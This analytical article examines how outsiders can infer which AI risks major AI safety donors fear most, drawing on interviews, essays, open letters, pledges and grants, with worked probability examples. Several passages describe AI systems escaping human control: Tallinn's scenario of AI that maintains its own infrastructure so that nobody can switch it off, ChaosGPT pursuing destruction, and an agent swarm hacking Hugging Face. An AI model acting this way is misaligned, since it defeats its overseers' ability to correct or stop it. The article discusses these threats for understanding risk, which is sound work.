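# How to infer AI safety donors' risk rankings from interviews, open letters and probability statements

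## What a donor's risk ranking is, and what evidence exists for it

A handful of wealthy people pay for much of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and they do not all fear the same things. A donor's risk ranking is the order in which that donor places the ways AI could go badly wrong. Charities try to guess it before they apply for money. Researchers and journalists try to guess it too, because researchers in a field with few funders tend to study what those funders worry about. Donors seldom publish a ranking, so outsiders infer one from interviews, essays, signatures on open letters, stated odds of catastrophe and grant records.

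### The donors

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Their grant recommendations come from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker they co-founded that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

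Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype, says he funded $51 million of grants in 2024. Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and recruits outside assessors to score them. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million of recommended grants for 2025.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes large, irregular donations. In 2021 he sent the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. He also writes at length, and his essay *d/acc* (2025) argues for technology that helps people defend themselves and spreads power out.

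In January 2015, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, gave the same institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). He now has a $16 billion foundation, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that most of its 2025 giving went to another Musk non-profit.

The seven co-founders of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, say they will give away 80% of their equity, which came to $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 stock market debut (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In its filing, the company calls the pledge voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

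Guessing donors' risk rankings has become urgent because of the Anthropic pledge. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion in its history. The Anthropic pledge is sixteen times that amount. It is unclear how much of it will go to AI safety, or to which part of AI safety.

### The threats

Four threats come up most in what these donors write and fund.

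Loss of control is the threat that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people cannot stop them. Some writers call it misaligned AI takeover, where "misaligned" means that a system's goals differ from the ones its makers intended. In a 2026 call for applications, the organisers of Tallinn's grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund warn that AI could replace the human species entirely.

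An engineered pandemic becomes an AI threat when AI helps someone design or build the pathogen. In a request for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving says new biological agents may be among the biggest risks to humanity. Its examples are viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Part of the worry is that AI might make it easier for people who now lack the training to create such agents.

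Seizure of power is the threat that a small group, which might be in a government or a company, uses AI to take and keep more control than it could ever have held with human helpers alone. The call for applications from Tallinn's round has a separate "Freedom Track" for work against such concentrations of power.

The fourth category is harms already under way: fraud, discrimination by automated systems, lost work, and profits that go to a few. These harms are smaller per event than those in the other three categories, and their possibility needs no argument.

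The four threats overlap. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Coefficient Giving's grantee Redwood Research helped to investigate. The hack is both a harm that has already happened and a small case of AI systems doing what nobody wanted, so a donor who cites it might have either threat in mind. Likewise, a terrorist or an AI system that had slipped out of control could cause a pandemic, so two donors with the same fear could classify it under different threats.

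A ranking also depends on which threats are being compared. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "Biology is by far the area I'm most worried about". He is comparing biology with cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology, all areas in which people might misuse AI. The comparison leaves out loss of control, so the sentence is no evidence of where he would rank that risk, although out of context it looks like a complete ranking with pandemics on top.

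### Three rankings that share a name

Suppose a donor says that one threat "worries me most". That could mean at least three things.

Ranking a threat first could mean that the donor thinks it is the most likely to happen, or that it carries the greatest expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that his organisation took up AI safety a decade ago as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". He was describing expected harm, so reading the quote as a claim that the threat was likely would get Coefficient's early view backwards.

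Ranking a risk first could also mean that the next grant would do the most good there. This depends on how easily money can reduce the threat and on how neglected it is, meaning how little money and effort it already receives. In the same interview, Berger said Coefficient does not spend more on American democracy because the cause is less neglected than others, though he agreed that the United States matters a great deal. Neglect alone does not make a grant valuable. Tuna told Stanford PACS that a problem may lack funders because it is very hard to make progress on.

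The three rankings can disagree sharply. The table uses invented figures for a donor who thinks all three large threats would be equally bad. The third column is the share of each threat's probability that the next $10 million would remove. The last column is the second multiplied by the third.

| Threat | Probability | Share removed by the next $10 million | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
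| Loss of control | 10% | 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Seizure of power | 5% | 0.05% | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 0.1% | 2 in 100,000 |

Loss of control ranks first by probability, at twice the chance of the next most likely risk, and also first by expected harm, because the harms are equal. It ranks last by the value of the next grant. The donor therefore believes that loss of control is the greatest danger but, consistently with that belief, gives the next grant to people working to prevent seizures of power. Someone who saw only that grant would misjudge which risk the donor considers greatest.

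If *p* is the probability of a threat, *H* the harm and *r* the share of the risk that the next grant removes, the first ranking sorts threats by *p*, the second by *p* × *H* and the third by *p* × *H* × *r*. Each step adds a quantity that is harder to know. The third ranking is also fragile. If the next $10 million removed a little over 0.025% of the loss-of-control risk instead of 0.01%, that threat would move from last place to first, and no one can measure *r* nearly that accurately. A donor who thought a permanent dictatorship three times as bad as the other outcomes would rank seizure of power first by expected harm (5% × 3 is more than 10% × 1) without changing any probability.

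The third ranking changes as causes receive money, since early grants usually achieve more than later ones. In the example, once enough funding has gone to seizure of power for *r* to drop below 0.04%, the pandemic ranks first, even though the donor's fears have not changed. Other people's giving has the same effect, so a donor may leave a cause simply because someone richer has started funding it.

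Some grantmakers build the third ranking into their procedure. In Tallinn's 2025 round, assessors had to estimate the marginal utility of funding each applicant, which is the good that each further dollar would do, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund computed the grants from those estimates. Occasionally a donor keeps the rankings apart in print. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, a small donor calls AI misalignment the biggest existential risk and separately judges policy and advocacy to be much more neglected than technical research. Readers usually have to infer which ranking a large donor is giving.

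### The evidence and what it costs

An interview takes a donor about an hour and carries some risk of embarrassment. The interviewer chooses the questions and often trims the answers. An essay takes days to write, and critics can quote it against its author for years. Buterin wrote *d/acc* after a year of responses, some critical, to an earlier statement of the same ideas. A post on a forum or social media takes minutes, so it can be franker than an essay but also more careless.

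Signing an open letter also takes only minutes, and somebody else wrote the words. The two most relevant letters are from 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published in March, asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, published in May, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Stating a p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, takes even less effort. Donors often give the number without a definition or a date, and they lose nothing if it is wrong.

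Unlike the evidence above, grants cost the donor money, though a given sum matters less to a richer donor. Pledges fall between statements and grants. For 2024, Tallinn pledged 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency. That came to $42 million, which anyone can compare with the $51 million he reports giving. The Anthropic founders' pledge is more than two thousand times larger, but it has no comparable schedule and they can withdraw it.

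Grant records can be misread even before anyone asks who chose the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 main round, but this can't all be credited to Tallinn, because the grant table names Moskovitz beside him on many entries. Apart from its founders' pledge, Anthropic plans a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares. However, Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that much of the company's public-benefit work, including AI safety research, will stay in-house. If the fund makes few safety grants, that will be weak evidence that the founders have stopped worrying about AI risk.

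Investments are the oddest evidence of a donor's risk ranking because the donor may profit from them. Moskovitz and Tallinn, for example, were both early investors in Anthropic. A person might buy a stake in an AI company out of fear, hoping that a careful company gets to powerful AI first, or to make money.

The time or money a donor spent is a useful first filter, since people rarely spend days or millions on an opinion they do not hold. The final test, however, should be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. A signature or a grant is informative about a donor's ranking only if a donor with a different ranking would have been less likely to sign or to make the grant.

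Suppose an outsider thinks a donor is equally likely to rank loss of control first or seizure of power first. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that 60% of donors who rank loss of control first would sign the extinction statement, and 50% of those who rank seizure of power first would. If the donor signs, the ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2, and the probability that the donor ranks loss of control first rises only from 50% to about 55%. A long essay by the donor arguing that loss of control is the more serious danger would be stronger evidence. If 30% of the first group would write one and only 3% of the second, the ratio is 10, and the probability rises from 50% to about 91%.

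For Musk's 2015 gift, the cost was high and the ratio was probably low. Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded the programme, and by that July 37 research groups had received a share of $7 million, according to Fortune (2015). Most of Musk's money was for technical AI research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Cambridge research centre CSER (2015). Open Philanthropy's account of its grant described the risks as both deliberate misuse and catastrophic accidents. A donor who feared misuse could have backed the programme about as readily as one who feared accidents, so the gift does little to separate those two hypotheses. It is much better evidence against a third hypothesis, that the donor had no serious worry about AI, because few unworried people were paying for this research in 2015.

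People who accept all of this still disagree about which evidence has the high ratios. Some trust donors' statements, because a donor who explains a fear at length and in public usually means it. Others discount signatures and probabilities, because people with quite different fears sign the same letter and give similar numbers. Others trust grants, because people give money less readily than opinions. Some distrust grants too, because staff and outside assessors choose many of them, and often aim them at gaps other funders have left.

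## The case for taking donors at their word: interviews, essays and posts

The best argument for starting with what donors say is that a grant record gives a recipient, a date and a sum, but no reason. Donors need words to name a threat, explain how it would happen, estimate its likelihood and compare it with another threat. Musk's 2015 gift, for example, doesn't show whether he feared misuse or accidents, but a couple of candid sentences from him could settle the question.

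Donors also correct people who misread their actions. Tallinn invests in AI companies, and people often ask him why, given his fears about AI. He answered in *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Lucas Perry. He said the companies would find the money elsewhere, so what matters is whose money his own displaces. Venture capital firms manage other people's savings and have a duty to pursue profit, he said, whereas he can give up a profit if pursuing it looks dangerous. Being an investor also got him into company kitchens, where he talked to engineers about the risks. Outsiders may not believe all of this, but they might never have thought of it from a list of his investments alone.

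A donor's reasons for a ranking also imply how that donor should rank other risks. A donor who says only that AI is worrying reveals almost nothing about those rankings. Tallinn, however, told Perry that nuclear war worries him less than AI because some people would survive a nuclear war and could rebuild. This implies that he ranks threats by whether they would kill everyone, and that he should also rank any other disaster that leaves survivors lower. Outsiders can then check his other statements against this rule.

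People can hold this view without believing every word a donor says, as long as they think a long explanation is rarely worth faking. How true that is varies a good deal from donor to donor.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz gave his fullest account in *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. Ben Thompson recorded it on 10 October 2025 for Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. Most of it is about Asana, the work-management software company Moskovitz had stopped running earlier that year. AI safety comes up near the end.

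He told Thompson that he had been investing in AI since 2012, and that when he met effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) who worried about it, he initially thought the danger was science fiction. He assumed developers would build advanced AI on machines cut off from the internet and switch it off if anything went wrong. He now calls that idea "so dumb", because connecting AI to the internet was the first thing developers did. He had also assumed that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, but then someone made ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy the world.

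His view of the technology also changed. Around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, he thought such systems would never scale up because they could not do maths. He later reviewed his predictions and found them "totally wrong". By 2025 he was "pretty much a short timelines person", meaning he thinks extremely capable AI may be only a few years away, and he gave this as one reason for stepping down as chief executive. He hedged by saying that his range of possible dates includes short ones, and that this is enough to justify acting now.

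All this is strong evidence that Moskovitz fears advanced AI, because someone trying to improve his image would be unlikely to volunteer that he had dismissed the danger for years. It is weaker evidence about when and why he changed his mind, since he was recalling 2012 thirteen years later.

It is much harder to get Moskovitz's ranking of AI threats from the interview. He states his conviction about biological misuse, for instance, in one unfinished sentence. In the transcript he starts to explain "the buyer risk stuff I became super convinced on" and calls the systems tools, but then Thompson asks about the lessons of experience. "Buyer" is almost certainly a mishearing of "bio", because Moskovitz had already said that his work on pandemics and his work on AI safety "meet in a very dangerous world", and he had compared some safety research to work in biology that can either help or harm.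 So he is convinced that AI makes biological attacks more dangerous, but he did not get to say whether he fears them more than loss of control.

He expects a "multipolar" world, in which many AI systems compete and none dominates, but he added "if we survive". He does not think any of the leading companies has much of a technical lead. The only exception he could imagine was a company, perhaps Anthropic, keeping its next coding models for itself. Someone who expects a multipolar world has less reason than most to fear that one group will use AI to take over, so he probably ranks seizure of power low. But this is an inference from a forecast, and Thompson asked whether one AI would win, not whether a few people might use it to seize power.

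Moskovitz therefore ranks AI and pandemics above the company he used to run, and probably above a seizure of power. He doesn't rank misuse against loss of control, and some of his examples involve both, such as ChaosGPT, a system that pursued a terrible goal because a person gave it one.

Over the next year he changed what he was asking for. In the interview he distanced himself from the effective altruists who wanted a pause, pointing out that he had not signed their letter. He recommended moving "a little slower in order to move fast", arguing that a bad accident would set everybody back. In November 2026, as Anthropic went public, he was blunter, telling The New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Jacobine (2026) reposted the article as *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. According to the article, he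 had also worried in several social media posts that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control, but that wording is the reporter's.

The statement is poor evidence that loss of control had moved to the top of Moskovitz's list of risks. Slower development would give people more time to prepare for an engineered pandemic, a rogue system or a coup, so a donor who feared any of these most could have said the same thing. The worry about racing was not new either. He had told Thompson that the researchers who thought GPT-2 was dangerous to release feared it would be the "starting gun" of a race, and did not think the model itself would take over. The statement is better evidence that Moskovitz thought the danger had come closer, or that gentler advice had failed.

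Tuna speaks in public less often than Moskovitz. Her remarks to Stanford PACS about why some problems lack funders were about choosing causes in general. In the statement to the Times, Moskovitz says that "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", but those are his words, and they give a motive for only one investment. Neither remark ranks one AI threat above another, and outsiders who write about what "Moskovitz and Tuna" fear most are mostly attributing his opinions to her.

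### Tallinn

Tallinn has talked publicly about AI risk for more than fifteen years, and the 2021 podcast is the closest any of these donors has come to an explicit ranking. Perry asked him how AI compared with synthetic biology, climate change and nuclear weapons. Tallinn first applied the criteria effective altruists use, which are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and said that AI came out much higher than any other risk. He then ranked "just existential risks", the ones that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He put AI first, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns" third, because AI and synthetic biology are both ideas less than a century old and the next century might well produce another.

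The first answer is close to a ranking of risks by the value of the next grant, and the second is a ranking by the danger itself. Donors rarely give both rankings, and AI comes first in each.

His reasons are more useful than the ranking itself. He trusts calculations that some people would survive even a nuclear winter, perhaps only a thousand, perhaps a few million, and he thinks that would be enough to rebuild. He said climate change is plausibly an existential risk, but probably not in the next fifty years, whereas AI could be one within ten. He ranked synthetic biology second because he had heard no strong argument that someone couldn't design an organism deadlier than anything evolution has made, and because the science was moving so fast. He added that he knows less about biology than about computers and defers to experts on it.

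He then gave a different kind of reason, that AI is the only one of these technologies that would help with the rest: "if you get AI right, we can fix the other technologies". A world that had dealt with engineered pandemics would still have to deal with AI. A donor could rank AI first for this reason alone, even if they thought a pandemic more likely. Tallinn had already been thinking this way when Krakovna (2015), in *Jaan Tallinn on existential risks*, quoted him advising people to attend to the areas "where you expect your marginal impact to be the highest". So when he says that AI comes first, it is worth checking whether he means the danger or the good he can do.

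Two other long interviews can show which of his views lasted. In Palladium's 2019 interview, *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'*, he discussed when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive. In late April 2026 he spoke to Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast.

| | Palladium, 2019 | Future of Life Institute, 2021 | Manifold, 2026 |
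|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | AGI most likely around the 2040s, barring other catastrophes | AI could be an existential risk within 10 or 50 years | Probably "years, not decades" |
| How it goes wrong | People build a system they cannot control, perhaps without understanding why it works | Companies and armies delegate decisions to machines that do not care about people | AI learns to sustain itself and no longer needs people |
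| What he wants done | Prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power | Build cooperation among AI researchers, starting inside the companies | Build public demand for rules, leading to international agreement |
| Synthetic biology | Did not come up | Second place | Did not come up |

Loss of control is the main danger in all three. He had also ranked synthetic biology second before the 2021 podcast. In 2018 he described it as a close second to AI because it costs less to use for destruction, but he kept AI first because people can use intelligence to control a pathogen and may not be able to use it against an AI.

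The dates changed a lot, and so did his account of how disaster would happen. He originally feared that a program in a laboratory would suddenly start improving itself, an idea he took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2026 he was asking people to imagine a company that replaces its staff with AI, department by department, until it has replaced even the chief executive and continues developing AI with no people in it. In this scenario, the economy then shifts towards serving machines, and data centres outbid farms for land. He warned Hsu that every detail he added made the scenario less likely, so the company is best taken as an illustration. He firmly holds, however, that once AI can maintain its own infrastructure, nobody will be able to switch it off.

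One of his changes is hard to reconcile with what he had said before. In 2019 he thought that if AGI was only ten years away, trying to get governments up to speed was "pretty much hopeless". In 2026 he thought AGI was years away, and he was trying to get governments up to speed. He may have changed his mind about governments, or he may see no better option. Either way, an outsider can't safely infer a donor's forecast from the remedy the donor recommends.

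The 2026 conversation also contains the best argument for taking Tallinn at his word. Some people in AI safety want to campaign on near-term worries that the public understands more easily, such as lost jobs, in the hope that the resulting rules will also reduce the risk of extinction. Tallinn told Hsu that he belongs to the opposite camp, which holds that people should say what they are actually worried about. He could be insincere about this too, but he keeps talking about extinction even though it is harder to persuade the public to worry about that than about unemployment.

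Tallinn also said that he loses no sleep over any of it. He said the conscious part of his mind does the worrying, while the intuitive part is "kind of clueless". Friends have told him to train himself to feel more alarmed. He admits this might make him more effective, but he would rather not. When he says AI is the greatest danger, he is reporting a conclusion he reached by reasoning. He does a good deal of street dancing in Tokyo, and someone who watched how he lives would not guess that he holds this view.

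### Buterin

Buterin's essays are useful because he separates two fears that other people often conflate. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he praised almost every kind of technology except AI. His reason was similar to Tallinn's for worrying less about nuclear weapons. He wrote that climate change, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would leave parts of civilisation standing, while a superintelligent AI that turned on people might leave no survivors. This ranks the risks by severity, so he could still think a pandemic much more likely.

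In the same essay, Buterin also expressed a fear of centralised control. He argued that AI could let a government or a company watch and manage everyone, and that some plans for making AI safe would make this more likely by giving one trusted group control of the technology. He had polled people on social media several times about whether they would rather see very advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group, and he reported that a majority chose the delay every time. He proposed speeding up defensive technologies such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software, an early form of the proposal in *d/acc*. In 2024 he discussed, among other things, how to regulate AI if you are afraid of governments on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

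In *d/acc*, he considered what to do if powerful AI came soon and milder rules were too weak. He described a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from several international bodies, which would have to authorise all of the chips or none. He would need such a system only because he fears AI itself. The all-or-nothing rule, which stops whoever controls the system from sparing their friends, would be needed only because he also fears central control.

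He does not clearly rank either fear above the other. His remarks on severity suggest that he would put AI turning on people above AI helping a tyrant if the two were equally likely. But he does not say that they are, and he is unwilling to accept much more of one danger to reduce the other. Neither "worried about extinction" nor "worried about power" would fully describe him on its own.

### What interviews do to the answers

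An interviewer's questions affect which threats a donor compares. Perry's list in 2021 included AI, synthetic biology, climate change and nuclear weapons, but not a seizure of power. Tallinn called stable global totalitarianism a form of existential risk only later in the conversation, when Perry raised the prospect of dictators who never die. The list may therefore partly explain why totalitarianism was not in his top three. But Tallinn evidently felt free to go beyond the list, since he added "unknown unknowns" himself, so the omission is still some evidence that he ranked totalitarianism lower.

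The questions were narrower in 2026. Hsu told Tallinn that he was also making a documentary, which would be almost entirely about existential risk and barely touch the economics of AI. Nobody asked about synthetic biology, so the blank in the table for that year is not evidence that Tallinn has stopped ranking it second.

A donor who gives the same answer to several interviewers probably means it, as the usual reply to this objection holds, but repetition is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tallinn is three times as likely to tell an interviewer "AI first" if he ranks AI first than if he ranks pandemics first. Starting from even odds, one such statement raises the probability that he ranks AI first to 75%. Three independent statements would raise it to about 96%. His statements are not independent, though, because speakers repeat themselves and these interviewers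 all invited him to talk about AI. If the second and third statements are each only 1.2 times as likely if he ranks AI first, the probability comes to about 81%. The reasons he gave in 2021 for placing the other threats lower are stronger evidence than another repetition would be.

Transcripts introduce errors of their own, which can affect the passages that matter most. The Stratechery transcript has "buyer" where the speaker said "bio". In the Manifold transcript, a second interviewer, John, asks whether existential risk is the main concern, and Tallinn's reply that the "main concern is that people will not live very long now" appears under John's name. A reader who searched only for Tallinn's lines would miss the plainest statement of his fear in the conversation. It is safer to check such sentences against the recording before relying on them.

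Donors also adapt their answers to their audience. In 2018 Tallinn explained why he had started describing AI as an environmental risk. He reasoned that people everywhere need the same narrow range of temperatures, so the Chinese could join a discussion about the environment more easily than one about human rights. In 2021 he told Perry that almost all existential risks would show up as environmental problems. Someone who had seen only the later remark might have taken him for an environmentalist. But he had in mind an AI that changes the planet regardless of whether people can live on it, so he was describing loss of control in environmental terms.

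Moskovitz told a business newsletter that careless AI development would cause an accident bad enough to hurt both Asana and the AI companies. He may well believe that, but it is also the argument most likely to persuade the newsletter's readers.

A sceptical interviewer also affects the answers by prompting denials. Thompson told Moskovitz that he was fairly critical of effective altruism, and Moskovitz spent much of the time that followed explaining what he did not believe. He said he does not want a government to nationalise one AI and use it to put down the others, and he doubts that many effective altruists do. Denials like this are among the clearest evidence outsiders get, since a donor has little reason to deny a view they hold unless it is disreputable. But they take up time the donor could have spent discussing their own fears.

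The worst mistakes come from reading excerpts out of context. A search of the Stratechery interview for superlatives will turn up Moskovitz saying he is "most spooked" by how many AI demonstrations run without access controls, but he was talking about the business software market. Amodei's line about biology being the area he worries about most can mislead in the same way, and his January essay contains at least one more example. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as saying that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Read alone, the second remark seems to rank AI companies as the second-greatest danger from AI. Amodei was discussing who might use AI to seize power, and he had just covered authoritarian governments.

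Amodei's essay runs to 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*), so most people will know it from excerpts. It takes several kinds of risk in turn, beginning with AI systems that act on goals of their own. That order is not a ranking unless Amodei says it is. A tedious but reliable way to avoid misreading such statements is to check which other risks the speaker was comparing each time they say "most" or "greatest".

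### Speakers with money at stake

Amodei's words raise a further problem because he is a future donor who also runs an AI company, and critics have read his warnings as serving its commercial interests. On 12 September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down the development of their models. The same day, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* had already criticised Amodei's January essay for treating the commercial race as beyond anyone's control when leaders like him are choosing to take part in it.

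Tallinn, who knows most of these executives, explained on Hsu's podcast why a company chief might talk about extinction without meaning it. Talented AI researchers know that the technology could get out of hand, he said, so they see a leader who admits the risk as more legitimate, and a dismissive one has trouble hiring. He took the billions that Mark Zuckerberg paid for AI researchers as some evidence that dismissive leaders have to pay more. Tallinn is still "pretty sure" that many of the leaders are sincere.

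If he is right about hiring, then a general warning from an AI executive has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a worried executive and a cynical one would both give it. Specific warnings can still be informative, depending on whom they help. A cynic running Anthropic would warn about the Chinese government, because that supports the export controls Amodei has asked for, which hold back foreign competitors. A cynic would also warn about terrorists using AI to make pathogens, because that is an argument against rivals giving their models away. Amodei may be sincere about both, but these warnings barely change the odds that he is.

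A cynic would have been less likely to write the passage about AI companies. In it, Amodei listed their data centres, expertise and daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of users as reasons to fear them, and said that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to do so. The passage gives regulators an argument they can use against Anthropic, even if blaming a whole industry is easy and candour wins trust.

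Amodei's call for a slowdown seems at first to go even further against his interests. In January he had argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would simply carry on. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September he wanted the companies to slow down. But he spoke a few days after a researcher had left Anthropic accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly said that they agreed. Tallinn had explained in April why agreeing is easy. A company that slows down alone drops out of a race that continues without it, so each company can endorse a slowdown and wait for the others to start. Musk's agreement is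 therefore weak evidence of what he fears.

The case for taking donors at their word is stronger when their fear is older than their financial interest. Tallinn met Yudkowsky in 2009 and decided that AI risk would be the most important subject in the world, long before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz, by contrast, was investing in AI while he still thought the danger was science fiction. But in November 2026 he asked a company he had helped to fund to slow down, in the same week that it went public, and he has arranged not to profit personally from his stake. Amodei has no comparable distance from Anthropic, so what he wrote about AI companies in January is better evidence of what he fears than the call for a slowdown that his rivals endorsed within a day.

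## The case against reading much into signatures

Signing an open letter is even easier than endorsing Amodei's call for a slowdown, as his rivals did. A signer shares any embarrassment with hundreds of others and doesn't have to explain anything. People who distrust signatures usually object that people with quite different fears can honestly sign the same text, so a signature hardly narrows down what the signer fears most. The strength of this objection depends on what each text commits a signer to.

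### What the two 2023 texts contain

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, makes its case for alarm by asking whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehood, automate away every job, build minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Anybody who answers no to one of these four questions has a reason to sign. The first two concern harms already under way, and the other two concern loss of control. The letter touches on seizure of power only in a remark about not leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The closest it comes to engineered pandemics is a footnote that lists gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, among the technologies society has already paused.

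Even the footnotes cite people who disagree with each other. One footnote cites a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues on the harms of large language models, alongside Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that escape human control. Bender dismisses the fear in Bostrom's book. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that when the extinction statement came out, she tweeted that people should worry about the real harm companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

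The institute wanted laboratories to make the six-month pause public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to expose synthetic material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. A signer formally endorses these remedies as well as the worry behind them, which makes both signing and refusing to sign harder to interpret. A donor who greatly feared losing control of AI might refuse because six months seemed useless, or because only the careful companies would comply, while a donor who dismissed that risk might sign to support watermarking.

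The extinction statement, published as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, has the opposite design. It is 22 words long and proposes no policy. It places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", so a signer could still think pandemics are worse. It gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign, as could someone who put it at one in two. It also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, which could happen through a machine takeover or, arguably, through a virus that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help. It doesn't cover a permanent dictatorship, because the dictator's subjects would still be alive, but a donor who fears seizure of power above everything could still sign.

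The Center deliberately kept the sentence short. Its stated aim was to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts take the most severe risks seriously, meaning that each of them would know the others did too. Meyer reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that with a longer text "people might object to small details". This was a sensible way to collect signatures, but a risk ranking consists largely of the details that the Center left out so that people who disagreed about them could all sign.

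Bill McKibben, the climate campaigner, signed, but his signature doesn't show that he now ranks AI above climate change. When Meyer asked why he would risk drawing attention away from climate change, McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings for decades and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges". Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who worked on pandemics at Open Philanthropy, also signed, as did Carl Robichaud, who worked on nuclear weapons at another funder, Longview Philanthropy. People's jobs are imperfect evidence of what they fear, but each of these men could sign without conceding that his own subject mattered less.

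Meyer suspected that the lack of detail also suited AI companies. Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had not signed the pause letter. Meyer thought the shorter statement let the companies advertise the power of their technology without committing to anything that might limit their options later.

### Which donors signed

EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* lists Musk and Tallinn among the leading signatories of the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's list for the extinction statement includes Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin and Bill Gates, whose foundation gives mostly to global health. Musk was not on it, as Meyer noticed the day it was published.

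| Donor | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Did not sign, by his own account | Signed |
| Vitalik Buterin | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Bill Gates | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Anthropic's co-founders | Daniela Amodei did not sign; others unconfirmed | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah signed |

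The pause letter leaked on social media before its planned release, and in its first days pranksters added people who had never signed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it had improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also conceded that "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

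Tallinn is the only donor in the table known to have signed both, and his signatures are probably the least informative. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), so he would have found it awkward to stay off either list whatever he feared most. Helping to set up one organisation and govern the other is much better evidence of his concern, and the reasons he gave Perry in 2021 are better evidence of his ranking.

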